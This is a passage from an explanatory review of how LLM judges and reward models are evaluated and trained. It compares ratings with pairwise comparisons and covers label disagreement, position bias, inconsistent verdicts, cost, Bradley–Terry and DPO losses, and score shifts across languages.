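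Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much loss this can cause. They show that when there are several responses to choose from, a single Bradley–Terry fit favours the one that wins the largest share of its comparisons, as the Borda count voting rule does. That response may not have the highest average utility, meaning its average value to users on a scale from 0 to 1.

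They measure the loss by distortion, the best possible average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

At β = 5, this is about 2.5, so in the worst case users would get about 40% of the best possible average utility. The lower bound for a single Bradley–Terry fit is about twice as high when β is large. These are worst cases, so they don't show how often real preferences are skewed enough to cause a serious loss.

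Adding more people can't solve the problem if each makes only one comparison, because the data then show only the average chance of winning. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that repeated comparisons by the same person can. If someone chooses A in nine out of ten repeats, their preference is probably stronger than if they choose it in six.

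The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to detect. But the result assumes each repeat is independent, and people may remember their earlier answer. Repeats are also rare in practice. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

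A mixed population may not fit any single set of Bradley–Terry scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting then finds the scores whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. (They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) Two teams could therefore learn different scores from the same population if they compared different pairs.

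Sometimes no set of scores can match the majority's preference on every pair. Suppose a third of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A judge that gives each response one score can get at most two of these three pairs right.

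### Do people agree more when they compare?

If comparisons were much more reliable than ratings, it would make sense to treat their order as correct when the two conflict. The best-controlled evidence on whether they are comes from a study of paintings rather than text. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts per category. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five aspects and also compared 612 pairs of them on each aspect.

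The same experts did both tasks, so differences between people can't explain the result. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. An individual expert's ranking agreed with the group's on 78.7% of pairs for comparisons and 69.4% for ratings.

Each painting had one rating per expert and aspect but appeared in about 24 comparisons, so part of this advantage could come from having more data. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgments. A five-point scale also forces ties among many of the 50 paintings, so a finer scale might have narrowed the gap.

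For text, the evidence is thinner and mixed. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of machine translation in which annotators agreed more when they worked on translations side by side than when they marked errors in one translation at a time. *PRE* (2024) found less agreement on comparisons than on ratings for tasks such as summarisation. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.46 for ratings and 0.30 for comparisons. But the annotators compared only pairs that had tied in the ratings, which are likely to be the hardest, so the lower agreement isn't good evidence against comparisons.

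Comparisons should do better than ratings partly because people use rating scales differently. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated texts from eight systems, and their average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.014, which means they barely agreed. If each person compared two texts instead, a general tendency to rate high or low would cancel out. But that would not have made these labels reliable, because the correlations between raters, which such tendencies don't affect, were only 0.17 to 0.18.

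Allowing ties adds another source of disagreement. Six people compared 120 pairs of answers for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), and the researchers kept the five who agreed best. In 63% of disagreements between two of these five, one person had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.68. If each side wins equally often, that means they chose the same answer about 84% of the time.

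Comparisons are therefore probably the better labels for order within a pair, but the direct evidence on chatbot responses is limited.

### When is low pairwise accuracy the labels' fault?

Suppose 25 people compare two responses, with no ties allowed, and 14 prefer A. A judge that always picks A matches a randomly chosen person from this group 56% of the time, and no judge can do better on that pair. If a benchmark uses one person's verdict per pair, the highest expected accuracy for any judge is the average share of people in the majority across all pairs.

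*TASTE* (2026) has the data for a real example, though on graphic designs and not text. Five people compared each pair. They were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1% and split three to two on 46.6%. A judge that always gave the majority answer would match a random rater on

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 74%

of pairs. An accuracy of 70% would therefore be close to the maximum, although it looks mediocre next to 100%.

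Using a majority vote as the label raises the highest accuracy a judge can reach, but the majority in a small group often differs from the majority in the whole population. The table shows how often a judge that always picks the response most of the population prefers would match the majority vote of a random group.

| Share of all people who prefer A | 1 labeller | 3 labellers | 5 labellers | 25 labellers |
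|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 56% | 59% | 61% | 73% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99% |

Five labellers are enough to identify the more popular response when 90% of people agree, but for a close pair, even a majority vote of 25 will pick the less popular response about a quarter of the time.

Disagreement also hides differences between judges. If a share m of people hold the majority view on each pair and a judge gives the majority answer on a share a of pairs, its expected accuracy against one person's labels is

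am + (1 − a)(1 − m).

When 56% of people prefer the same response in a pair (m = 0.56), a judge that picks the majority's choice 80% of the time scores 53.6%, and one that guesses scores 50%. A benchmark would need about 750 such pairs to reduce the margin of error to that 3.6-point difference.

One check is to compare how often the judge agrees with a person to how often two people agree with each other. Two random people agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². Under this simple model, the judge agrees with a person more often than another person would only if a is greater than m, meaning that it picks the majority view more often than a typical person does. *ReFigBench* (2026) reports such a result for reconstructed scientific figures, again outside text. The judge matched individual people on 72.4% of the pairs where they picked a winner, more often than two annotators agreed with each other.

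By this standard, the labels are probably a large part of the problem in Bansal and colleagues' data, because GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with the majority verdict almost as often as a fourth person did. The labels are a poor explanation when people agree closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between two of them was 0.967. But this figure needs some care to interpret, because it pools responses to different prompts.

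A more direct check is to score the judge separately on pairs where people agree, though such pairs can be scarce. In MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found agreement within both groups on only 27.6% of pairs. Low accuracy on those pairs would suggest that the judge is at fault. High accuracy would be less informative, because people tend to agree on pairs with an obvious winner.

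More labels help only with some kinds of disagreement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, from causes such as inattention or unclear instructions, from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experiences. Extra annotators average out random mistakes, but if the population itself is split 56 to 44, they only measure the split more precisely. The choice of annotators can then decide the label. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from a dataset, the majority label for whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

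A judge can still be wrong on a pair that divides people, if the benchmark allows ties. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that LLM judges picked a winner about as often when annotators were split as when they agreed. When people disagree, it is hard to say which response should have won, but a judge that reports a clear winner overstates how much they agree.

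## Does it help to have the judge compare the two responses directly?

Instead of having the judge rate each response separately, a developer can show it both in one prompt and ask which is better. This nearly eliminates ties, and in the largest matched test, most of the verdicts that replaced ties were right. But in other tests, judges picked the better response less often when they compared responses than when they rated them, because an irrelevant feature or the order of the responses swayed the verdict.

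### What comparison can recover

Landesberg had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs using both ratings and direct comparisons. For the ratings, the response with the higher score won. For the comparisons, GPT-5 saw both responses and answered A, B or "tie".

| Measure | Ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tie rate | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy on untied pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy with ties half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
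| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

GPT-5 had given both responses the same rating in 3,662 pairs whose reference labels differed. When it compared these responses directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of the pairs, and 78.5% of its picks were right. Breaking the ties by coin toss would have got half right, so these pairs account for roughly 15 of the 20 points by which accuracy improved. GPT-5 could tell many of the tied responses apart, but its ratings were too coarse to show the difference.

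The recovery figures seem to be accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0% and a perfect judge scores 100%. Guessing between two responses is right half the time, so a judge with accuracy p recovers 2p − 1 of the possible improvement. That gives 21.0% for the ratings and 61.2% for the comparisons, almost exactly the published figures. A measure of quality would give more weight to pairs with a large quality gap. GPT-5 made fewer mistakes on those pairs, so comparison may have recovered more than 61% of the possible gain in quality.

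The sample includes 500 easy control pairs, each with a deliberately unhelpful response. These pairs raise accuracy for both formats but don't explain the difference between them. If both formats ordered all 500 correctly, accuracy on the other 6,500 pairs would be about 57% for ratings and 79% for comparisons. A more serious doubt is that the reference labels may come from GPT-5. If they do, the test shows that GPT-5's comparisons match its own labels better than its ratings do.

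### Choosing among four responses

The advantage of direct comparison is less certain when the judge picks the best of four responses. Landesberg first reused existing comparisons on 3,741 prompts and ranked the responses by how often they won. Recovery rose from 20.7% with ratings to 51.3%, and the judge picked the best response on 40.8% of prompts, up from 31.8%. But only about one prompt in 5,000 had all six possible comparisons among the four responses, and he treats the result as exploratory.

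He then ran a stricter test with complete sets of comparisons. He also simulated using only four comparisons per prompt, to match the number of tokens the ratings used (tokens are the word fragments that language models process and developers pay for).

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery with 4 ratings | Recovery with 6 comparisons | Recovery with 4 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
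| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Ratings did better than comparisons with both judges, even though the full set of comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. With so few prompts, neither difference is conclusive, and oddly, both judges did better with four comparisons than with six. GPT-5's ratings also worked unusually well here, so ties had hurt its results less than in the main test. Still, the result suggests that a large gain on pairs may not carry over to best-of-n selection.

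A larger test supports the same conclusion. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges evaluate 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts, with GPT-4's scores as the reference. In one format, the judge rated each response from 0 to 100. In another, it compared every pair of responses to a prompt once, and the response with the best average result won.

| Judge | Tie for first place, ratings | Tie for first place, comparisons | Best response picked, ratings | Best response picked, comparisons |
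|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 5% | 60.7% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 10% | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 47% | 4% | 53.7% | 37.8% |

Direct comparison removed most of the ties for first place, but all three judges picked a best response less often than they did without it. Nemotron did little better than random choice, which would have picked a best response on 35.7% of prompts. A low tie rate is therefore not evidence that a judge's choices are good.

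### Irrelevant features sway comparisons more

One explanation is that a judge that sees two responses together is swayed by any difference between them, whether or not it matters. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* tested this on MT-Bench with four open models as judges. The researchers recorded which response each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing response to be more assertive, more complex in its wording or more flattering, without changing its content. They then asked the judge again.

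The rewritten response won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the two directly, but only 9% when it rated them separately. The rates were similar for all three kinds of rewriting, and the two 70-billion-parameter judges picked the rewritten response at least as often as the two small ones did. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and combined the results, so a preference for the first or second response is unlikely to explain the difference.

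A low flip rate doesn't show that a judge is accurate, because a judge that gave every response the same rating would never flip. A second experiment therefore measured accuracy. Each prompt had three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as replying in exactly three paragraphs. One response followed all three instructions, and the other broke at least one. Judges usually identified the better response with both direct comparisons and ratings. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, accuracy fell sharply for comparisons but barely changed for ratings. The drop for comparisons was largest when the worse response broke only one or two instructions.

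Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that whether direct comparison helps depends on the pairs being judged. They used 1,131 human judgments of ordinary responses from MT-Bench and 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, a benchmark in which the worse response looks good but doesn't follow the instruction.

| Judge | Misleading pairs, ratings | Misleading pairs, comparisons | Ordinary pairs, ratings | Ordinary pairs, comparisons |
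|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Rating each response separately worked better on the misleading pairs, while comparing the two directly worked better on the ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers used expected scores, which rarely tie, for the misleading pairs but the judge's plain ratings for MT-Bench. On the misleading pairs, the disadvantage of comparing shrinks from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, so the choice of method may matter less with newer judges.

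The judges often identified the flaw but chose the flawed response anyway. Jeong and colleagues asked for an explanation before each verdict and read 100 explanations that led to a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse response but gave that flaw too little weight against the response's appealing qualities.

This suggested a remedy called PREPAIR, in which the judge first analyses each response without seeing the other, then reads both analyses and compares the responses. On the misleading pairs, accuracy rose from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 68.0% to 78.1% for GPT-4o-mini. For both models, this matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of their ratings. On the ordinary pairs, PREPAIR kept most of the advantage of direct comparison, though GPT-4o-mini lost three points.

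Language is another irrelevant feature that can sway judges. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that most judges favoured English answers over answers in other languages, even when the English answer was wrong. They didn't test ratings, so their study can't show whether comparing responses directly makes this bias worse.

### Position bias

Many judges that compare two responses favour one position in the prompt regardless of content, which is called position bias. This probably explains part of the poor results in Gondara and colleagues' test, where the response listed first in the data always appeared first in the prompt. On prompts with four responses, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the last one 44.6% of the time and Nemotron chose the first one 67.5% of the time. Without position bias, each figure should be close to 25%.

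To measure the bias, they ran 500 comparisons per judge in both orders and turned each verdict into a number v, from +2 if the first position won clearly to −2 if the second did. Let q be the judge's preference for response A over response B, and b its preference for the first position. Then

v = q + b when A comes first, and v = −q + b when B comes first.

The position bias b is half the sum of the two verdicts, and q is half their difference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B favoured the second position, with an average b of −0.33, while Nemotron favoured the first, with an average b of +0.89.

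If the judge has to name a winner, it picks the same response in both orders only when q is larger than b in absolute size. Otherwise it picks the same position twice, and the winner flips. Flips should therefore be most common on close pairs. Brocai and Becker (2026) confirmed this in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, using school reading passages that teachers had ranked by difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini picked the same passage in both orders for 96% of pairs in the quarter with the largest differences and 66% in the quarter with the smallest.

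The direction of position bias is hard to predict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 72% of questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared summaries, and when it picked the same position in both orders, it chose the second 91% of the time.

The layout of the prompt may explain some of this. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles, all cut to a similar length. Swapping the order of the two summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. Judges mostly favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders 52 times as often as it picked whichever came second in both. When the article came last,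 it picked the second 3.6 times as often as the first.

### Why swapping the order brings ties back

The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the winner flips. Bansal and colleagues used this rule for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends it. The rule stops position from deciding the winner, but a judge that flips on 53% of pairs would record ties on at least 53%, not far below the 59.8% tie rate that GPT-5 had with ratings.

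Swapping doesn't make a forced choice more accurate on average, either. Suppose a judge flips on 40% of pairs and is right on 75% of the others. If each flip counts as half right, its accuracy is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 50% = 65%. Its average accuracy in a single order is also 65%, because on each flipped pair it is right in one order and wrong in the other. But swapping keeps either response from gaining from its position, and it shows the developer which verdicts depended on the order. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) averages the accuracy of the two orders, which gives the same result as counting flips as half right on pairs where the reference has a winner.

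A graded verdict can break some of these ties. Suppose the judge's bias toward the first position, b, is 0.33 and its preference for A, q, is 0.20. The judge then favors the first response by 0.53 when A comes first and by 0.13 when B does. The first response wins both times, but half the difference between the two margins equals the 0.20 preference for A. The judge's probabilities for "A", "B" and "tie" can also break ties, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* combined them across both orders.

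The judge can also declare ties itself. When Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" option and asked the judge to consider each criterion separately before deciding, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65%. That figure doesn't count pairs the judge called equal in both orders, so some of the improvement comes from replacing reversed verdicts with consistent ties. Allowing ties is more honest than forcing a choice, but a developer who must pick one response still needs another way to choose.

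### Cycles

Separate comparisons can contradict one another. If a judge prefers response A to B, B to C and C to A, its preferences form a cycle, and no set of scores fits all three. Counting wins leaves the responses tied, since each has won once and lost once. Ratings can't produce a cycle, because any list of numbers can be put in order.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how far judges' verdicts are from a consistent ranking. For each of 650 questions, the judge compared all 15 pairs of six answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. They counted the fewest verdicts they would have to change to get a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. The answers came from six models of very different ability in an easier set, and all from Gemini-2.5-Flash in a harder one.

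| Judge | Pairs with inconsistent verdicts, easier set | Pairs with inconsistent verdicts, harder set | Changes needed, harder set | Changes due to order alone, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.08 | at least 3.75 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.70 | at least 6.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.87 | at least 8.60 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 6.52 | at least 4.98 |

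Most of the changes come from pairs that get conflicting verdicts in the two orders, not from cycles. At least one of the two verdicts on such a pair has to change to fit any ranking. The last column multiplies the share of these pairs by 15 to find how many changes they require, which is more than 90% of the total for all three models. The figures for people aren't directly comparable because a different person judged each order, so they include disagreement between people.

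Cycles are rare once unstable verdicts are excluded. Zarei and colleagues found cycles in at most 1.7% of the sets of three summaries where the judge had a consistent winner for all three pairs, while random verdicts would produce cycles in 25%. In some settings, though, fewer than one set in six had three consistent winners. Brocai and Becker, who counted flips as ties, found essentially no full cycles with any of six judges. Between 4% and 29% of their sets of three had a milder inconsistency, in which A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. We would expect this from a judge that can't detect small differences but can detect their sum.

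Judges contradict themselves more often when each comparison runs only once. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Llama-3-70B preferred A to B and B to C but failed to prefer A to C in 7.6% of cases, and Llama-3-8B did so in 10.8%. Most contradictions therefore seem to come from position bias and close pairs rather than a stable circular preference.

Some inconsistent verdicts may arise because the judge applies different standards in different comparisons. When Feng and colleagues had the judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair, inconsistent verdicts fell by 16.1%. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends tournaments over comparisons with a single opponent, so that one contradictory verdict has less influence on the result.

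### The cost of comparing every pair

Rating n responses takes n calls to the judge. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, or n(n − 1) in both orders.

| Responses | Ratings | Comparisons, one order | Comparisons, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 32 | 32 | 496 | 992 |

Comparing two responses takes no more calls than rating them, but the gap grows with more responses. For the mathematics test with 512 problems and 32 attempts at each, comparing every pair of attempts at the same problem in both orders would take about 508,000 calls, instead of 16,384 for rating. Each call is also longer, because it contains two responses. In Landesberg's four-response test, six comparisons used 2.4 times as many tokens as four ratings with GPT-4.1-mini and 2.1 times as many with GPT-5, even though each pair was judged in only one call.

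The total cost can still be small. Feng and colleagues needed 19,500 comparisons for their 650 questions, compared with 3,900 ratings for a single set, but they estimate that the comparisons cost less than $7 with an inexpensive model. Cost matters more when a system has to choose among many responses for every user prompt.

A knockout tournament among n responses needs only n − 1 comparisons, or 2(n − 1) if the judge compares each pair in both orders, but one mistake can eliminate the best response. With four responses, the best one has to win twice. If the judge is right in 80% of comparisons and its mistakes are independent, the best response wins the tournament 64% of the time.

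Rating every response once and comparing only those that share the top score takes fewer calls than comparing every pair. Rating n responses takes n calls, and further calls are needed only if there is a tie for the top score. Direct comparison was 78.5% accurate on pairs that GPT-5's ratings had tied, which is a good reason to try this, although that test didn't involve choosing among more than two responses.

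### When a comparison only forces a choice

A judge that compares two responses directly can pick a winner almost every time, whether or not it has a reason to. GPT-5 picked one in 97.9% of the pairs it had rated equally, and it was usually right. But the judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* also picked one in 93% to 98% of pairs in which both responses followed every instruction and differed only in style. A tie was the right answer for these pairs, because the prompt allowed ties and told the judges to consider only whether the responses followed the instructions. When the same judges rated the responses separately, they gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of these pairs.

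A simple way to detect forced choices is to give the judge two copies of the same response. Gondara and colleagues did this 4,000 times per judge. Qwen3.5-9B called a tie 99.6% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 95.8%, but Nemotron did so only 42.3% of the time and otherwise mostly favoured the first copy. A judge can pass this test and still have position bias, as Qwen and DeepSeek did when the responses differed.

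Separate ratings and direct comparisons also disagree more often when the choice is harder. In Feng and colleagues' easier set, the response that GPT-5-Chat rated higher also won the direct comparison in 78% of pairs. In the harder set, where all the answers came from one model, this fell to 42%. Some of the disagreement probably comes from tied ratings, the kind of conflict that TrustJudge tries to reduce. These figures also don't show which format was right.

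A developer can test this on pairs of responses that the judge rates equally but people do not. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as half right. If accuracy is well above 50%, the judge can detect differences that its ratings don't express, and direct comparison is worth the extra computation. This is most likely with a capable judge, a coarse rating scale and responses that differ in a quality the judge is meant to assess. If accuracy is close to 50%, the comparison is effectively picking at random and hiding a tie that the ratings would have shown. If it is below 50%, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo on the misleading pairs, the judge is consistently choosing for the wrong reason, and picking at random would be more accurate.

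## Do reward models and preference-trained models show the same split?

They do, partly because of how developers train them. Training on ratings mostly teaches a reward model which prompts get good responses. Training on comparisons teaches it to order responses but doesn't fix the overall level of its scores. Chatbots trained on preferences have their own split. They write responses that people like, but when given two responses, they often assign the higher probability to the worse one.

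### Two training formulas

Of the two reward models that Bansal and colleagues built, the ratings-trained one minimises

L_ratings = average of (σ(f(x, y)) − a)²,

where a is the rating of response y to prompt x, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and f is the model's output. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. The comparison-trained model minimises

L_comparisons = average of −log σ(g(x, y_w) − g(x, y_l)),

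where g is the model's score, y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l is the one that lost. The σ term is the Bradley–Terry probability that y_w wins, so the loss is small when that probability is high.

A model needs very different knowledge to score well on each formula. In Landesberg's main test, differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference labels. The table shows how three imperfect models would score on such labels.

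| What the model has learned | Squared error removed | Comparison loss | Pairs in the correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall average | 0% | 0.69 | 50%, by guessing |
| Each prompt's average | 81% | 0.69 | 50%, by guessing |
| Only the differences within prompts | 19% | below 0.69 | 100% |

A model that predicted ratings perfectly would also order every pair as the ratings do, so the ratings formula is sound in principle. But a model with limited training data can reduce its error most by learning about prompts, and noise in the ratings makes the remaining 19% harder to learn.

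The comparison loss has the opposite weakness, because it leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, proves this by adding to every score a number c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

[g(x, y_w) + c(x)] − [g(x, y_l) + c(x)] = g(x, y_w) − g(x, y_l),

so the loss stays the same.

Suppose a reward model gives two poems scores of 2 and 1, and two computer programs scores of −3 and −4. It may order both pairs correctly, but a pass mark of 0 would accept both poems and reject both programs, even if the programs were better. Training on comparisons between responses to the same prompt does not correct this, because it pushes the winner's score up exactly as hard as it pushes the loser's down, which puts no direct pressure on their average.

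That average depends on the network's starting point and on what it learned from other prompts, so it may still carry some information. The reward models that Jiang and colleagues tested matched human ratings across prompts better than they matched human comparisons, so the training formula alone doesn't determine how a reward model will behave.

### Which training works better?

Bansal and colleagues tested their two reward models in 2023 with best-of-64 selection. They had too few human labels to train the models, so they used labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo. It provided 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons, but labeled nearly half of the comparisons as ties. After the ties were dropped, there were about as many comparisons as ratings.

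Alpaca-7B then wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model picked one. People judged the picks against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Alpaca response | Win rate, human comparisons | Gain, human comparisons | Gain, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.9% | | |
| Picked by the ratings-trained model | 39.2% | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Picked by the comparison-trained model | 45.1% | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

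Bansal and colleagues conclude that each form of evaluation favours the reward model trained on the same form of label. But with 553 prompts, the margin of error for a difference between two win rates is about 6 points, if we treat the two rates as independent. The comparison-trained model's lead of 5.9 points under human comparisons is therefore borderline, and the ratings-trained model's lead of 0.7 points under human ratings could easily be chance. An equally good explanation of the results is that the comparison-trained model is better at picking responses and human ratings are too coarse to show it.

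The same pattern appeared when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons before training, so it probably depends on the labels as well as the formula.

In a later experiment, ratings worked better as labels than side-by-side comparisons did. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, had Llama-3.1-70B label responses in several ways, turned the labels into pairs, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter chat model on each set of pairs, so only the labelling method differed. The trained model averaged 43.5 points over five benchmarks when Llama had scored each response on its own, and 41.5 when Llama had seen two responses at once. The model averaged 34.0 before training, so the label format mattered much less than training at all.

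Accuracy on a benchmark of pairs also poorly predicted which labels would train the best model. A reward model had 94.3% accuracy on RewardBench and Llama-3.1-70B had 84.0%, but the model trained on the reward model's labels had an average score 1.4 points lower than the one trained on Llama's.

Llama's plain scores also produced better training data than its expected scores, although expected scores usually order more pairs correctly. One possible reason is that expected scores turn near-ties into training pairs. He and colleagues got their best results from pairs scored two or three points apart on a ten-point scale.

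### Correct order, shifting scores

Training on comparisons doesn't fix the overall level of a model's scores, and that level can vary in ways that pairwise accuracy doesn't detect. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models and four LLM judges the same RewardBench prompts and responses in 23 languages, using professional translations. Both responses in each pair were in the same language, so raising all scores in that language by the same amount wouldn't change how a judge ranks the pair.

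The LLM judges' average scores for the same content ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi on a scale of 1 to 5. Reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web. One reward model, BTRM-Qwen, correctly ordered 98% of English chat pairs and 97% of Arabic ones, but its Arabic scores were 0.63 standard deviations higher.

English was among the lowest-scoring languages when judges rated each response separately. This may be compatible with the earlier finding by Zhou, Luo and colleagues that most judges favour English answers, because the judges in that study compared answers in different languages directly.

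The shift matters when a developer uses one pass mark for every language. Zhou and colleagues set the mark so that about half of all responses would pass, and found that acceptance rates differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. On safety prompts, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B had 93% pairwise accuracy in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. These acceptance rates cover only the worse response from each pair, so the higher rate means more bad responses got through.

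They describe pairwise accuracy as varying by no more than 5% within each evaluator, but their full results show larger differences. On chat prompts, URM-LLaMA's accuracy was 97% in English and 56% in Hebrew, and Skywork-LLaMA's was 99% in English and 74% in Hebrew. Checking accuracy in each language would have revealed a problem with Hebrew, though not the size of the shift in Ukrainian.

Their accuracy figures also count ties as correct. This makes little difference for reward models, whose scores rarely tie, but it inflates the accuracy of LLM judges that use a five-point scale. A judge that gave every response a 3 would have an accuracy of 100%.

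Comparison training can't be the whole cause, because the prompted judges show a similar shift. Zhou and colleagues found that scores tended to be higher in languages where the text was harder for the underlying model to predict. Language still made a difference after they controlled for this.

Correcting for each language's average score reduced the gaps in acceptance rates by 61% on average, without changing the order of any pair. But this correction requires knowing the language. When the researchers put English text around Hindi content, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English. The acceptance rate under the English pass mark was 75%, instead of the intended 50%.

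### Chatbots that write well but rank badly

Developers use preferences to train chatbots as well as reward models. A chatbot assigns a probability to any response, equal to the product of the probabilities of its tokens. We can therefore check whether it gives the response people prefer a higher probability than the other one.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, call the share of pairs that pass this check ranking accuracy. A pair passes if

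π(y_w | x) ≥ π(y_l | x),

where π is the chatbot's probability for a response to prompt x. An exact tie counts as correct, but ties are rare. Most of the preference-trained models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. The table shows four of them on AlpacaFarm, a set of human comparisons.

| Model | Accuracy using the average per token | Accuracy using the whole response |
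|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 42% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 53% | 42% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 40% |

The probability of a whole response falls with every token, and people often prefer longer responses, which helps to explain the figures below 50%. Averaging over tokens removes most of this penalty but leaves accuracy barely above chance. (Results for another dataset, UltraFeedback, aren't comparable with 50%. There the model had to put four responses in exactly the right order, and guessing would succeed only 4% of the time.)

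Chen and colleagues study ranking accuracy because many training methods are designed to make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones, but they don't recommend it as a measure of a chatbot's quality.

### Why training rarely reverses the order

Preference training starts from an existing model, called the reference model, and discourages large changes from it. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss is

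L_DPO = average of −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ),

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and β is a constant that the developer chooses. This is the comparison loss from before, with the score g replaced by β log(π/π_ref).

Zhao derives it from the older approach, which trains a reward model first and then trains the chatbot to earn high rewards while staying close to the reference model. The ideal chatbot for a reward r satisfies

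r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels within each pair, just as c(x) did.

A response's score under DPO therefore measures how much more likely training has made it, not how likely it is. Suppose the reference model was eight times as likely to write the worse response as the better one, and training makes the better one four times as likely relative to the worse. The chatbot is still twice as likely to write the worse response, so ranking accuracy counts the pair as wrong.

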